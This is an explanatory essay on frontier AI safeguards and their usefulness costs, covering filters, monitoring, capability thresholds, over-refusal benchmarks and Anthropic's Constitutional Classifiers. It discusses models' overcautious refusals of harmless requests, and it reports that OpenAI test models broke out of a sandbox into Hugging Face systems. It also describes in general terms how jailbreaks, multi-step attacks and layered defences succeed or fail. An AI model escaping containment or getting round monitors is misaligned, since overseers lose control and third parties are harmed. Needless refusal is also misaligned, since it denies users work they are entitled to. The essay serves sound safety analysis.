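# Safeguards and usefulness in frontier AI models: the trade-off, and the incentives to improve it

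## What safeguards on frontier models do, and what they cost

Safeguards on a frontier AI model are the measures that keep it from causing or helping with serious harm. Most of them also make the model less useful to people who mean no harm. Suppose a security engineer at a hospital learns of a flaw in the software that runs the patient-records server. She asks an AI model how an attacker would exploit it, because she wants to check that her repair works. A criminal who has found the server asks the same question in the same words, so the text doesn't show which of them is asking. Answering both would help the criminal attack the server, while refusing both would leave the engineer to work out the attack by hand or trust a repair she hasn't tested.

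A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write software, discuss virology and draft a contract. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can use such a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them. A safeguard can be part of the model, a system around it, or a rule about who may use it. Some safeguards are risk-specific, meaning that they target one kind of harm, such as biological weapons, and should not affect any other use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, for instance by presenting a criminal's question as research for a novel. The usefulness cost of a safeguard is what legitimate users or the developer lose because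 of it, such as an afternoon of an engineer's time.

### Where a safeguard can act

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, surveyed its members' practices in June 2025. The survey focused on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human control. A developer can act against these dangers in six places.

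- Before training, the developer can take documents on weapons or attack methods out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them.
- Further training on examples and ratings can then shape the model's behaviour, so that it declines harmful requests even where it could fulfil them.
- Filters, usually classifiers that score text for harm, screen requests on the way in and answers on the way out.
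- Account checks establish who a user is and which abilities that user may reach, and some developers lift certain safeguards for users they have verified.
- Monitoring after use means searching the logs for patterns that no single request gives away, and closing accounts where necessary.
- Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter or account check.

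Each of these safeguards has known weaknesses. A developer can't delete all the material on pathogens that would help an attacker without ruining the model for medicine, because the same material helps people develop vaccines. Deletion doesn't always work either, since a user can paste the missing knowledge back into the conversation. Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying abilities in place, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusals. A filter that judges one message at a time can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts.

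*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from some 30 countries, collected developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate fell somewhat between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to how the newest ones perform, but it explains why developers stopped looking for a single safeguard that would be enough on its own.

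They layer safeguards instead, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. The reasoning is partly arithmetic. If one layer lets through a tenth of harmful requests and a second lets through a tenth of what remains, only one request in a hundred passes both. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker who studies the whole system can design an attack that breaks each layer in turn. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which this worked. Each added layer also gives the system another chance to block the engineer by mistake.

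Developers can also layer safeguards across the stages of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, then testing and closely monitoring them while only OpenAI staff use them, and then protecting against misuse at scale once outside customers have access. Safeguards that start during research slow the developer down before the model has earned any money.

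### Capability thresholds

Developers don't put every layer of safeguards on every model. Most have published a safety framework, which ties the strength of the safeguards to what the model can do. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and if the results reach a preset level, called a capability threshold, it must add stronger safeguards under the framework before going ahead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set such thresholds, all twelve include safeguards on deployment, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

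OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

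On 7 August 2026, internal tests of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, gave results strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the upper level, Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days later, still called the evidence preliminary, but the company had already acted on it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra under its strictest controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model that involved tools, such as running code. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

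OpenAI also gave a second reason for tightening its controls. In July, other OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills had broken out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The threshold therefore can't explain OpenAI's whole response, but it does explain the special treatment of Astra.

On 1 September company officials told reporters that Astra needed additional safety measures before launch. They also said it could spot more security vulnerabilities than OpenAI's most advanced public model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). The hospital's engineer would want that ability. By design, thresholds tighten the safeguards in the field where the model has just become most valuable, for her as much as for the criminal.

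It is uncertain how much protection this provides. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the fuller February review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have so far done little to check compliance. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the leadership may accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for or govern the company that would bear the burden of reading the framework strictly.

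### Four costs and who bears them

Safeguards most visibly harm users whose legitimate requests are refused. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as developers patch one jailbreak after another, the model becomes overcautious and starts to decline ordinary medical questions. Filters also block legitimate requests when developers set them to catch nearly everything harmful, because stricter thresholds produce more false positives. Other harms are harder to notice. If a developer has removed some of the training data on pathogens, a vaccine researcher may get a weaker answer with no sign that anything is missing. Refusals and weaker answers can also harm people who never use the model, such as patients whose records are on a server run by an engineer the model failed to help. AI safety researchers may lose their accounts because their probing of a model looks like misuse.

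The second cost is computing, which falls first on the developer. The cheapest detectors are linear probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it works. A classifier trained for the purpose tends to cost more, and a general language model instructed to judge each message often costs more still. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the inference computing (the work of running a trained model) that it covers. The 20% applies only to monitored computing, so if a company monitored a quarter of its inference, the total would rise by 5%. OpenAI says the figure varies with the kind of work.

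Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring. Customers could still face higher prices or tighter usage limits, because chips that are busy with monitoring can't serve users.

The third drawback is delay and lost privacy, which affect everyone who uses the model, including people whose requests are never blocked. Screening slows each answer. Monitoring requires logs, so a doctor's or a lawyer's conversation stays on record. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees review some of the content that automated systems flag. Account checks require users to prove who they are. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that for people who handle classified or otherwise sensitive material, strict control over who gets access may be more suitable than detailed monitoring of what they do.

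Developers may also be able to refuse fewer requests if they keep good records of what users ask. Searching old logs takes few resources and reveals patterns that a real-time filter would miss. Users would then get more answers but have less privacy, because the developer keeps their requests.

Finally, safeguards can slow the developer's own work. Help Net Security reports that stricter security in OpenAI's research environments took substantial engineering effort and brought "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to safer systems. These included safety research, although it was given priority.

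Anthropic took on a longer delay in November 2026, when it moved the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January at the earliest. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on its successors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was adding more than 100 others.

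In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the comparison is fair, and it shows that the harm a delay does to a company depends on what its competitors do in the meantime. The delay would hurt Anthropic far less if every company paused for the same six weeks.

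### The "alignment tax" and the dispute over the trade-off

The term "alignment tax", now mostly of historical interest, covers some of these drawbacks. It refers to the ability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave well. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a loss in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They relied mainly on a mild method, a long prompt that steers the model towards being helpful, honest and harmless, and found that it did not hurt the performance of large models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did find a tax in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse on several public tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training material back in greatly reduced the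 loss. Both papers study models that are many generations old, and neither covers filters, logs or delays.

The broader claim has lasted longer than the term. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues write that "there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness", and that limiting certain abilities can hurt a company commercially. Their example is coding, a skill that customers pay for but that also helps attackers. They write this in a passage about keeping dangerous abilities out of a model in the first place, where the trade-off is hardest to dispute. Three months later the same group wrote more cautiously of "potential trade-offs" between stronger safeguards and performance or usefulness. Theoretical work also supports the claim. *Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues that the update cites, argues that safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning.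 *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Glukhov and colleagues on attackers who piece together what they need from a model's ordinary answers. Glukhov and colleagues show that defending against such attackers means giving up some usefulness.

The opposing view is that some safety training makes models more useful, and its best-known evidence comes from the same InstructGPT paper. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the smaller model did what people asked. It is debatable how far this counts as safety training, since the raters who produced the training data put helpfulness first. A clearer example may be the honesty training that OpenAI described in August 2026, which is meant to make models more truthful about their own actions and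 limits. A coding assistant that reports that its repair failed is safer than one that hides the failure, and engineers would rather work with it.

Both views can be right, because they concern different safeguards. Training a model not to mislead users or botch tasks takes away nothing a legitimate user wants, but withholding an attack method denies the hospital's engineer information she wanted, and better behavior from the model won't make up for that. To give her the method, the developer needs some evidence beyond her question, such as proof of her identity or of her right to test that server.

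## How the cost of a safeguard is measured

A filter that checks only the text of a question must treat the hospital engineer and the criminal alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Stopping her request would be a false positive, which is a harmless request that a safeguard stops or diverts, and letting his through would be a miss. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that the safeguard stops, and the miss rate is the share of all harmful requests that it lets through. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a filter can avoid all misses by stopping every request, or all false positives by stopping none.

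### Stricter settings and better techniques

Most filters give each request a score and stop it if the score exceeds a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter misses fewer harmful requests but stops more harmless ones. Each threshold gives a combination of these two error rates, and plotting all the combinations gives a curve. The safety-usefulness frontier consists of the best combinations that any available technique can reach. A stricter setting only moves a developer along the frontier, so missing fewer harmful requests without stopping more harmless ones requires a better technique, which moves the frontier itself.

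Telling which has happened requires both error rates from before and after the change, measured on the same harmless requests and against attacks of equal strength. If both rates fell, the new system is better than the old one, though perhaps only because the old one lagged behind what was already possible. If one rate fell and the other rose, these figures alone don't show which system is better. Suppose an old filter catches 90% of harmful requests and stops 0.4% of harmless ones, while its replacement catches 95% and stops 0.8%. The developer can raise the replacement's threshold until it stops only 0.4% of harmless requests. If it still catches 93% of harmful ones, it is the better filter at that rate. If it now catches 88%, it is the worse filter, and it caught more before only because its setting was stricter. The comparison should also hold computation and delay fixed, since a larger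 classifier is often more accurate.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured how a change of setting affected Mistral-7B, a small open model. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), the model wholly or partly refused 1.6% of 250 harmless questions, but it also complied with even the most dangerous requests. With a system prompt that told it to behave safely, it complied with fewer dangerous requests, but its refusals of harmless ones rose to 18.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 8.4% of the harmless questions and all but one of the 200 harmful ones, so a model could already combine safety and usefulness much better in 2023 than Mistral-7B did.

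*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models and found that those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. That is what one would expect if most developers were choosing different points on a similar trade-off curve. Newer models usually rejected fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, but successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo also rejected fewer harmful ones. A falling refusal rate by itself is therefore not evidence that the trade-off has improved.

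### Rare harms and many false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-positive rate can flag many harmless requests for every harmful one. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those and misses 5. The table shows the other results at two false-positive rates that both sound negligible.

| | False-positive rate 0.05% | False-positive rate 0.38% |
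|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges stopped each day | about 5,000 | about 38,000 |
| False alarms for each catch | about 53 | about 400 |
| Share of stopped exchanges that were harmful | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| Sessions of 100 exchanges with at least one false alarm | 4.9% | 31.7% |

Both filters catch the same 95 attackers, so replacing the 0.38% filter with the 0.05% one would be a real gain in technique.

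The last row matters most to someone who uses a model all day. At the lower rate, a harmless exchange gets through with probability 0.9995, so 100 in a row get through with probability 0.9995^100, or about 95%. At the higher rate the figure is 68%, so nearly a third of sessions of that length hit a false alarm. An AI agent that works through a coding task in hundreds of steps would be even more likely to hit one. The calculation assumes that the exchanges are independent, but in practice they aren't, because someone who asks one question about pathogens will probably ask another. False alarms would therefore be concentrated in fewer sessions and interrupt them repeatedly.

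At these rates, more than 98% of the exchanges that the filter stops are harmless, so the share of traffic it stops is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. People can check that estimate by reading a modest random sample of the stopped exchanges. Misses are much harder to find, because in the example only about one in 2 million of the exchanges that pass the filter is harmful, and nobody can read that many. Developers therefore have to estimate misses from test attacks, which may be weaker or stronger than what real criminals try. As a result, a plot of the frontier will often combine a fairly reliable estimate of usefulness with a much less reliable estimate of safety.

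### When blocking is worth it

Whether 53 false alarms are a fair price for one catch depends on what each error costs. Let *B* be the loss from stopping a harmless request and *H* the harm from answering a harmful one, and let *p* be the probability that the request at hand is harmful. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, because the loss occurs only if the request was harmless. Answering has an expected loss of *pH*. The developer should block when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

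*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If losing the answer costs a harmless user $10, and answering a harmful request does $9,990 of damage, the developer should block any request whose chance of being harmful is above a threshold of 10/10,000, or 0.1%. That includes a request that is 99% likely to be harmless. Requests between the threshold and 50% are probably harmless, but the developer blocks them on purpose. This band is called the safety margin, and it is widest for the most severe harms.

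A filter's raw score is not the same as *p*. Suppose a request resembles a type that makes up 1,000 times as large a share of attackers' requests as of other people's. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful overall, the probability that this one is harmful is still only about 1%.

*B* and *H* are hard to estimate. *B* should include the losses of people who never see the refusal, such as patients whose records stay exposed. *H* should count only the harm the answer adds. If an attacker could have found the same text in a library, or could get it from the model by rephrasing the question, blocking him prevents little harm. For a biological weapon, reasonable people may disagree about *H* by a factor of a thousand.

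A good filter makes some of that disagreement irrelevant. In the example with 5,000 false alarms, blocking everything the filter flags is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 53 times *B*, and answering everything it passes is worthwhile if *H* is less than about 2 million times *B*. Two people whose estimates fall between those limits can use the filter as it stands without settling their dispute. If *H* were 10 million times *B*, the developer would have to keep the model out of that field altogether unless it could build a filter with far fewer misses.

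The averages in the table are misleading for a change of threshold, which should be judged by how many false alarms come with each additional catch. Suppose the developer tightens the filter, raising catches from 95 to 97 and false alarms from 5,000 to 15,000. The average is now about 155 false alarms per catch, but the two additional catches came with 10,000 more false alarms, or 5,000 each. The stricter setting is therefore worth having only if *H* is more than 5,000 times *B*.

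With a fallback, the developer sends a flagged request to a less capable model, which changes both terms of the rule. The harmless user still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality; call that *b*. The attacker gets an answer too, and it may still do some harm, *h*. Diverting a request therefore prevents *H* − *h* of harm at a cost of *b*, and is better than answering it in full when

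*p* > *b*/(*b* + *H* − *h*).

Suppose that in the example above the weaker answer costs a harmless user $1 and still enables $990 of damage. The threshold drops from 0.1% to about 0.011%, so the developer should divert requests about one-ninth as suspicious as those it would have been willing to block. It would answer normally below a probability of 0.011%, use the fallback from there to about 0.9%, and refuse above that, where blocking becomes better than diverting.

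A fallback justifies a wider margin only if the share of the harmless user's loss that remains, *b*/*B*, is smaller than the share of the harm that the fallback still prevents, (*H* − *h*)/*H*. In the example, a tenth of the loss remains and the fallback prevents nine tenths of the harm. If the weaker model were almost as useful to the attacker and the fallback prevented only $300 of damage, the threshold would rise to 0.33%, and the developer ought to divert fewer requests than it would have blocked. A developer that uses a fallback should also report diverted requests separately, because a count of refusals would leave them out and harmless users would seem to lose nothing.

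### How over-refusal tests are built

People outside a company rarely have access to its traffic, so they rely on over-refusal tests, which are collections of harmless prompts that a model might wrongly decline. Röttger and colleagues wrote the prompts for XSTest by hand. The test has ten types of safe question, with 25 of each, and each type resembles a dangerous request in a different way. Some use words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), some have a harmless target (how to kill weeds), and others ask about video games or historical events. The test also has 200 harmful questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions but fail the harmful ones.

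Röttger and colleagues also read and labelled every answer themselves, separating full from partial refusals. Llama 2, a Meta model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, often by lecturing the user before answering. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals are counted.

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. To build it, Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted open model write about 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts meant to sound harmful but be harmless. Three other models judged the results, and a prompt entered the test if the majority considered it safe. If the judges flagged a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt counted as safe if the judges found the answer harmless. The paper estimates that if a tenth of the candidates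 were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too, or roughly 1,400 in a set of this size. Models lose points for refusing these prompts, even though refusing is correct.

Scores on such tests are much higher than refusal rates in ordinary use because the tests are designed to provoke refusals. Randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few, so Cui and colleagues collected prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, refused 73% of the 80,000 prompts. Most of its users presumably asked about nothing of the kind, so that figure doesn't estimate how many of them it turned away. The test's hard subset is even less like ordinary use. It consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had already refused, which makes those models look worse than a model that wasn't used to select the prompts and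 wrongly refuses different ones.

A filter's false-positive rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set one filter's threshold to block about 1% of 805 general instructions. At the same threshold, the filter blocked 15% of a sample from OR-Bench and 26% of another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A low score can be misleading too. When Cui and colleagues published their test, newer models such as Llama 3 could already answer nearly all of XSTest, so XSTest could no longer be used to tell good models from better ones. These tests are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts and for finding the kinds of question a model wrongly refuses. Measuring how often users run into a refusal requires data from real usage.

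### What several layers cost together

The study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, published in August 2026, also tested how layering several safeguards affects harmless requests. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Two filters that needed little compute looked for unusual text, two probes read the model's internal activity, and a guard model classified requests and answers. A system prompt primed Vicuna to refuse. The last safeguard scrambled some characters in several copies of the prompt, had the model answer each copy, checked whether most of the answers were refusals or compliant, and returned one from the majority. A request got through only if every layer admitted it.

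The harmless requests were 100 prompts that matched the harmful ones in a standard jailbreak test, plus 400 from OR-Bench. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a filter stopped the request or Vicuna declined it. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8% of the matched prompts. With one safeguard at a time, the false refusal rate on those prompts ranged from 8% to 39%.

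From those separate results, one would expect the full system to refuse 60% of the matched prompts, the share that at least one safeguard refused. It refused 83% (with 100 prompts, the margin of error is 74% to 89%). It also refused 398 of the 400 OR-Bench prompts. The additional refusals came from interactions between safeguards. Two of them change what the model reads, and together they made it decline 23 matched prompts that no single safeguard had refused.

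The six layers added to the guard model gave little extra protection against the study's main attack. With the guard model alone, the attack succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 74% for unprotected Vicuna, and false refusals were at 26%. Adding the other six layers lowered the attack's success rate to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and raised false refusals to 83%. On these figures, the full system is far from the frontier, but this conclusion depends on the attack. Another attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time. The priming prompt, which didn't help against the first attack, cut this one's success rate from 22% to 7%. Some of the extra layers may therefore be worth the additional false refusals against attackers of that kind.

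A commercial system is unlikely to refuse 83% of harmless requests. The study's prompts were designed to look harmful, each test consisted of a single message, and both models are years old and have 7 billion parameters. The other model, Llama 2, was so cautious that it refused half of the matched prompts with no safeguards and all of them with all seven, so its results don't show how the layers combine. Even with larger systems, a developer can't add up the false positives of separate layers and trust the total, but has to run harmless requests through the whole system.

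### How the cost varies by language

Refusal counts also miss answers that are merely worse, which may be more common in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, also published in August, tried to measure the whole loss. They took four open models and made a second version of each by removing from its weights the internal pattern associated with refusing. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, in English and in translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "Safety Cost" in a language is how often the modified version won, so 50% means that the two were equally good.

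Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is consistently higher for people who don't write in English, but their averages support this for only two of the four models. The average cost in the other five languages was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Gemma-3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5, but only 0.6 points higher for Llama-3.3 and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that doesn't take effect outside English, but their own data only weakly support this explanation. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and an average of 7% in the other languages, and it was safer in Chinese than in English.

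For Gemma-3, the gap between languages looks real. Safety training reduced its unsafe answers by about 78 percentage points in English and 77 in Chinese, but the loss of usefulness was about 17.5% in English and 33.6% in Chinese. Because the protection was nearly equal, a stricter setting can't explain the difference, and Chinese speakers got a worse combination of safety and usefulness. Gemma-3's average gap was 19.3 points on the sensitive prompts but 6.2 on 300 ordinary instructions that don't come near any safety boundary. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared on the ordinary instructions. Part of the gap on the sensitive prompts comes from the length of the answers. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8 for Qwen2.5.

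Outright refusals accounted for most of the loss in usefulness on the hardest prompts. On the easier ones, both versions usually answered, and the judge preferred the answer with more practical detail. In one example, both versions explained how to test security cameras, and the judge preferred the one without safety training because it also covered alarm systems and record-keeping. Counting refusals would have missed this small difference.

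These results call for caution for two reasons. First, all of Gemma-3's averages are below 50%, so the judge preferred the safety-trained version in every language, and only the size of its lead varied. "Cost" is a loose term for that difference. Second, removing the refusal pattern only approximates a model that never had safety training. Yoon and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a small pretrained Qwen3 model twice, once with safety data and once without, and again found a lower cost outside English. They had enough compute to check only one family of models, so they did not check Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, where the cost was higher outside English. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models.

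Filters are also less accurate in some languages than in others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters in seven Southeast Asian languages, with an English version of every prompt for comparison. Its main measure summarises, over all possible thresholds, how well a filter finds harmful text without flagging harmless text. On a scale of 100, the filters scored between 5.4 and 6.1 points lower on average in the Southeast Asian languages, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. Because the measure covers every threshold, a developer can't close the gap by changing the threshold and would need a filter that is more accurate in these languages.

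### What averages hide

A single overall refusal rate can hide which users a safeguard affects most, such as speakers of a particular language. It can also hide which kinds of questions are refused. In the XSTest results, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions (6.4%). Thirteen of those 16 were about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 fully refused more than half of the questions in that category and none in seven of the other nine.

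False refusals could also be concentrated on requests that people in one profession need for their work. The service described above, with 10 million exchanges a day and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, might have 1,000 users who are virologists, each sending five harmless requests a day. If the filter blocked all 5,000 of their requests and no one else's, the overall rate would still be 0.05%. The company could truthfully report that 99.95% of harmless requests get through, even though the model was useless to every virologist who had paid for it.

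To notice this, the developer would have to break the rate down by subject, language and kind of user, and count the people affected as well as the requests. Some of that requires knowing users' occupations, which reduces their privacy. The breakdown should also follow the same users over time, because a virologist who gets refusals all week will probably stop asking. Her requests then drop out of the data, and the false-positive rate falls.

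## Filters that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters on any commercial model. They screen requests to Claude, and Claude's answers, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described one generation in January 2025 and its successor a year later, and for both it gave figures on computation, refusals and resistance to attack. Those figures help to show how much of the change between generations came from a better technique and how much from using the old one at a different setting.

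### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic makes such a filter. Staff first write a set of rules in plain English, called a constitution. The rules name what the filter should block, such as help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, and what it should let through, such as high-school chemistry or the uses of common medicines.

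Next, a language model that has not been trained to refuse writes example requests that fall under each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic makes more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless text from contractors. Including the examples made from the rules about harmless content improved the filter's resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that has learned to tell harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry can run at a stricter setting without blocking the harmless kind.

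Anthropic then trains two language models on the examples. One scores the request before Claude answers. The other scores the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it updates its estimate of how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes the threshold. Users can read the answer as Claude writes it, but something harmful may appear before it stops. In a test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, that happened about 1.2% of the time.

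The last step is to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues limited how many refusals they would tolerate, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. They did not try to estimate the harm from a missed jailbreak. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals in longer conversations and stop at most 5% of single questions. On the over-refusal test OR-Bench, it could add at most 5 percentage points of refusals.

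### The first version as a starting point

The best-known results for the first generation come from two different systems. The prototype covered all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic invited red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic estimates that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much to be usable as a product.

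The improved version had smaller classifiers, new thresholds and rules that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with generated attacks, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

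Sharma and colleagues estimated the classifiers' computing cost from token prices and a sample of real traffic, in which the average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Because the classifiers generate very little text, about 97% of their cost came from processing input that Claude had already processed.

The classifiers burdened chemists more than the average user. Of 1,000 chemistry-related requests from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% without any filter, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% of easier exam questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of jailbreaks, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

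In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days of the week-long trial, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack because participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

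### Judging the answer together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began work on the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by rebuilding the older design and having red-teamers attack it. The rebuilt version's output classifier scored each answer without the request. This was a structural weakness because an answer can look harmless alone but clearly harmful next to the request.

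Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the request, then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that request as Claude writes. This increased the filter's computation by half, because a larger classifier now had to read the answers too.

The researchers measured protection by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries from red-teamers. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the rebuilt older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but with so few vulnerabilities, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time if the two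 systems were equally strong.

### A cheap first stage

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the small classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the larger one costs *c*₂, and a share *r* of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

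*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂.

In their system, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything, and most of that cost came from the first stage. The actual cost fell further, to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's, but much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

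If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, a more accurate classifier checks it, so the user never notices the false alarm. But the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, because it never receives the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, and used the second stage to filter out the false alarms. OpenAI also used a two-tier filter in 2025, in which the first tier only checked whether the content was related to biology.

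### Probes that reuse the model's own work

The remaining expense was the first stage, which still read every conversation again. While Claude processes a token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token and then discards. A linear probe reuses them. For activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it computes a raw score

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

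and converts this to a probability between 0 and 1. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled exchanges. A positive weight means that a high value of that activation suggests harm, and a negative weight means that it suggests the opposite.

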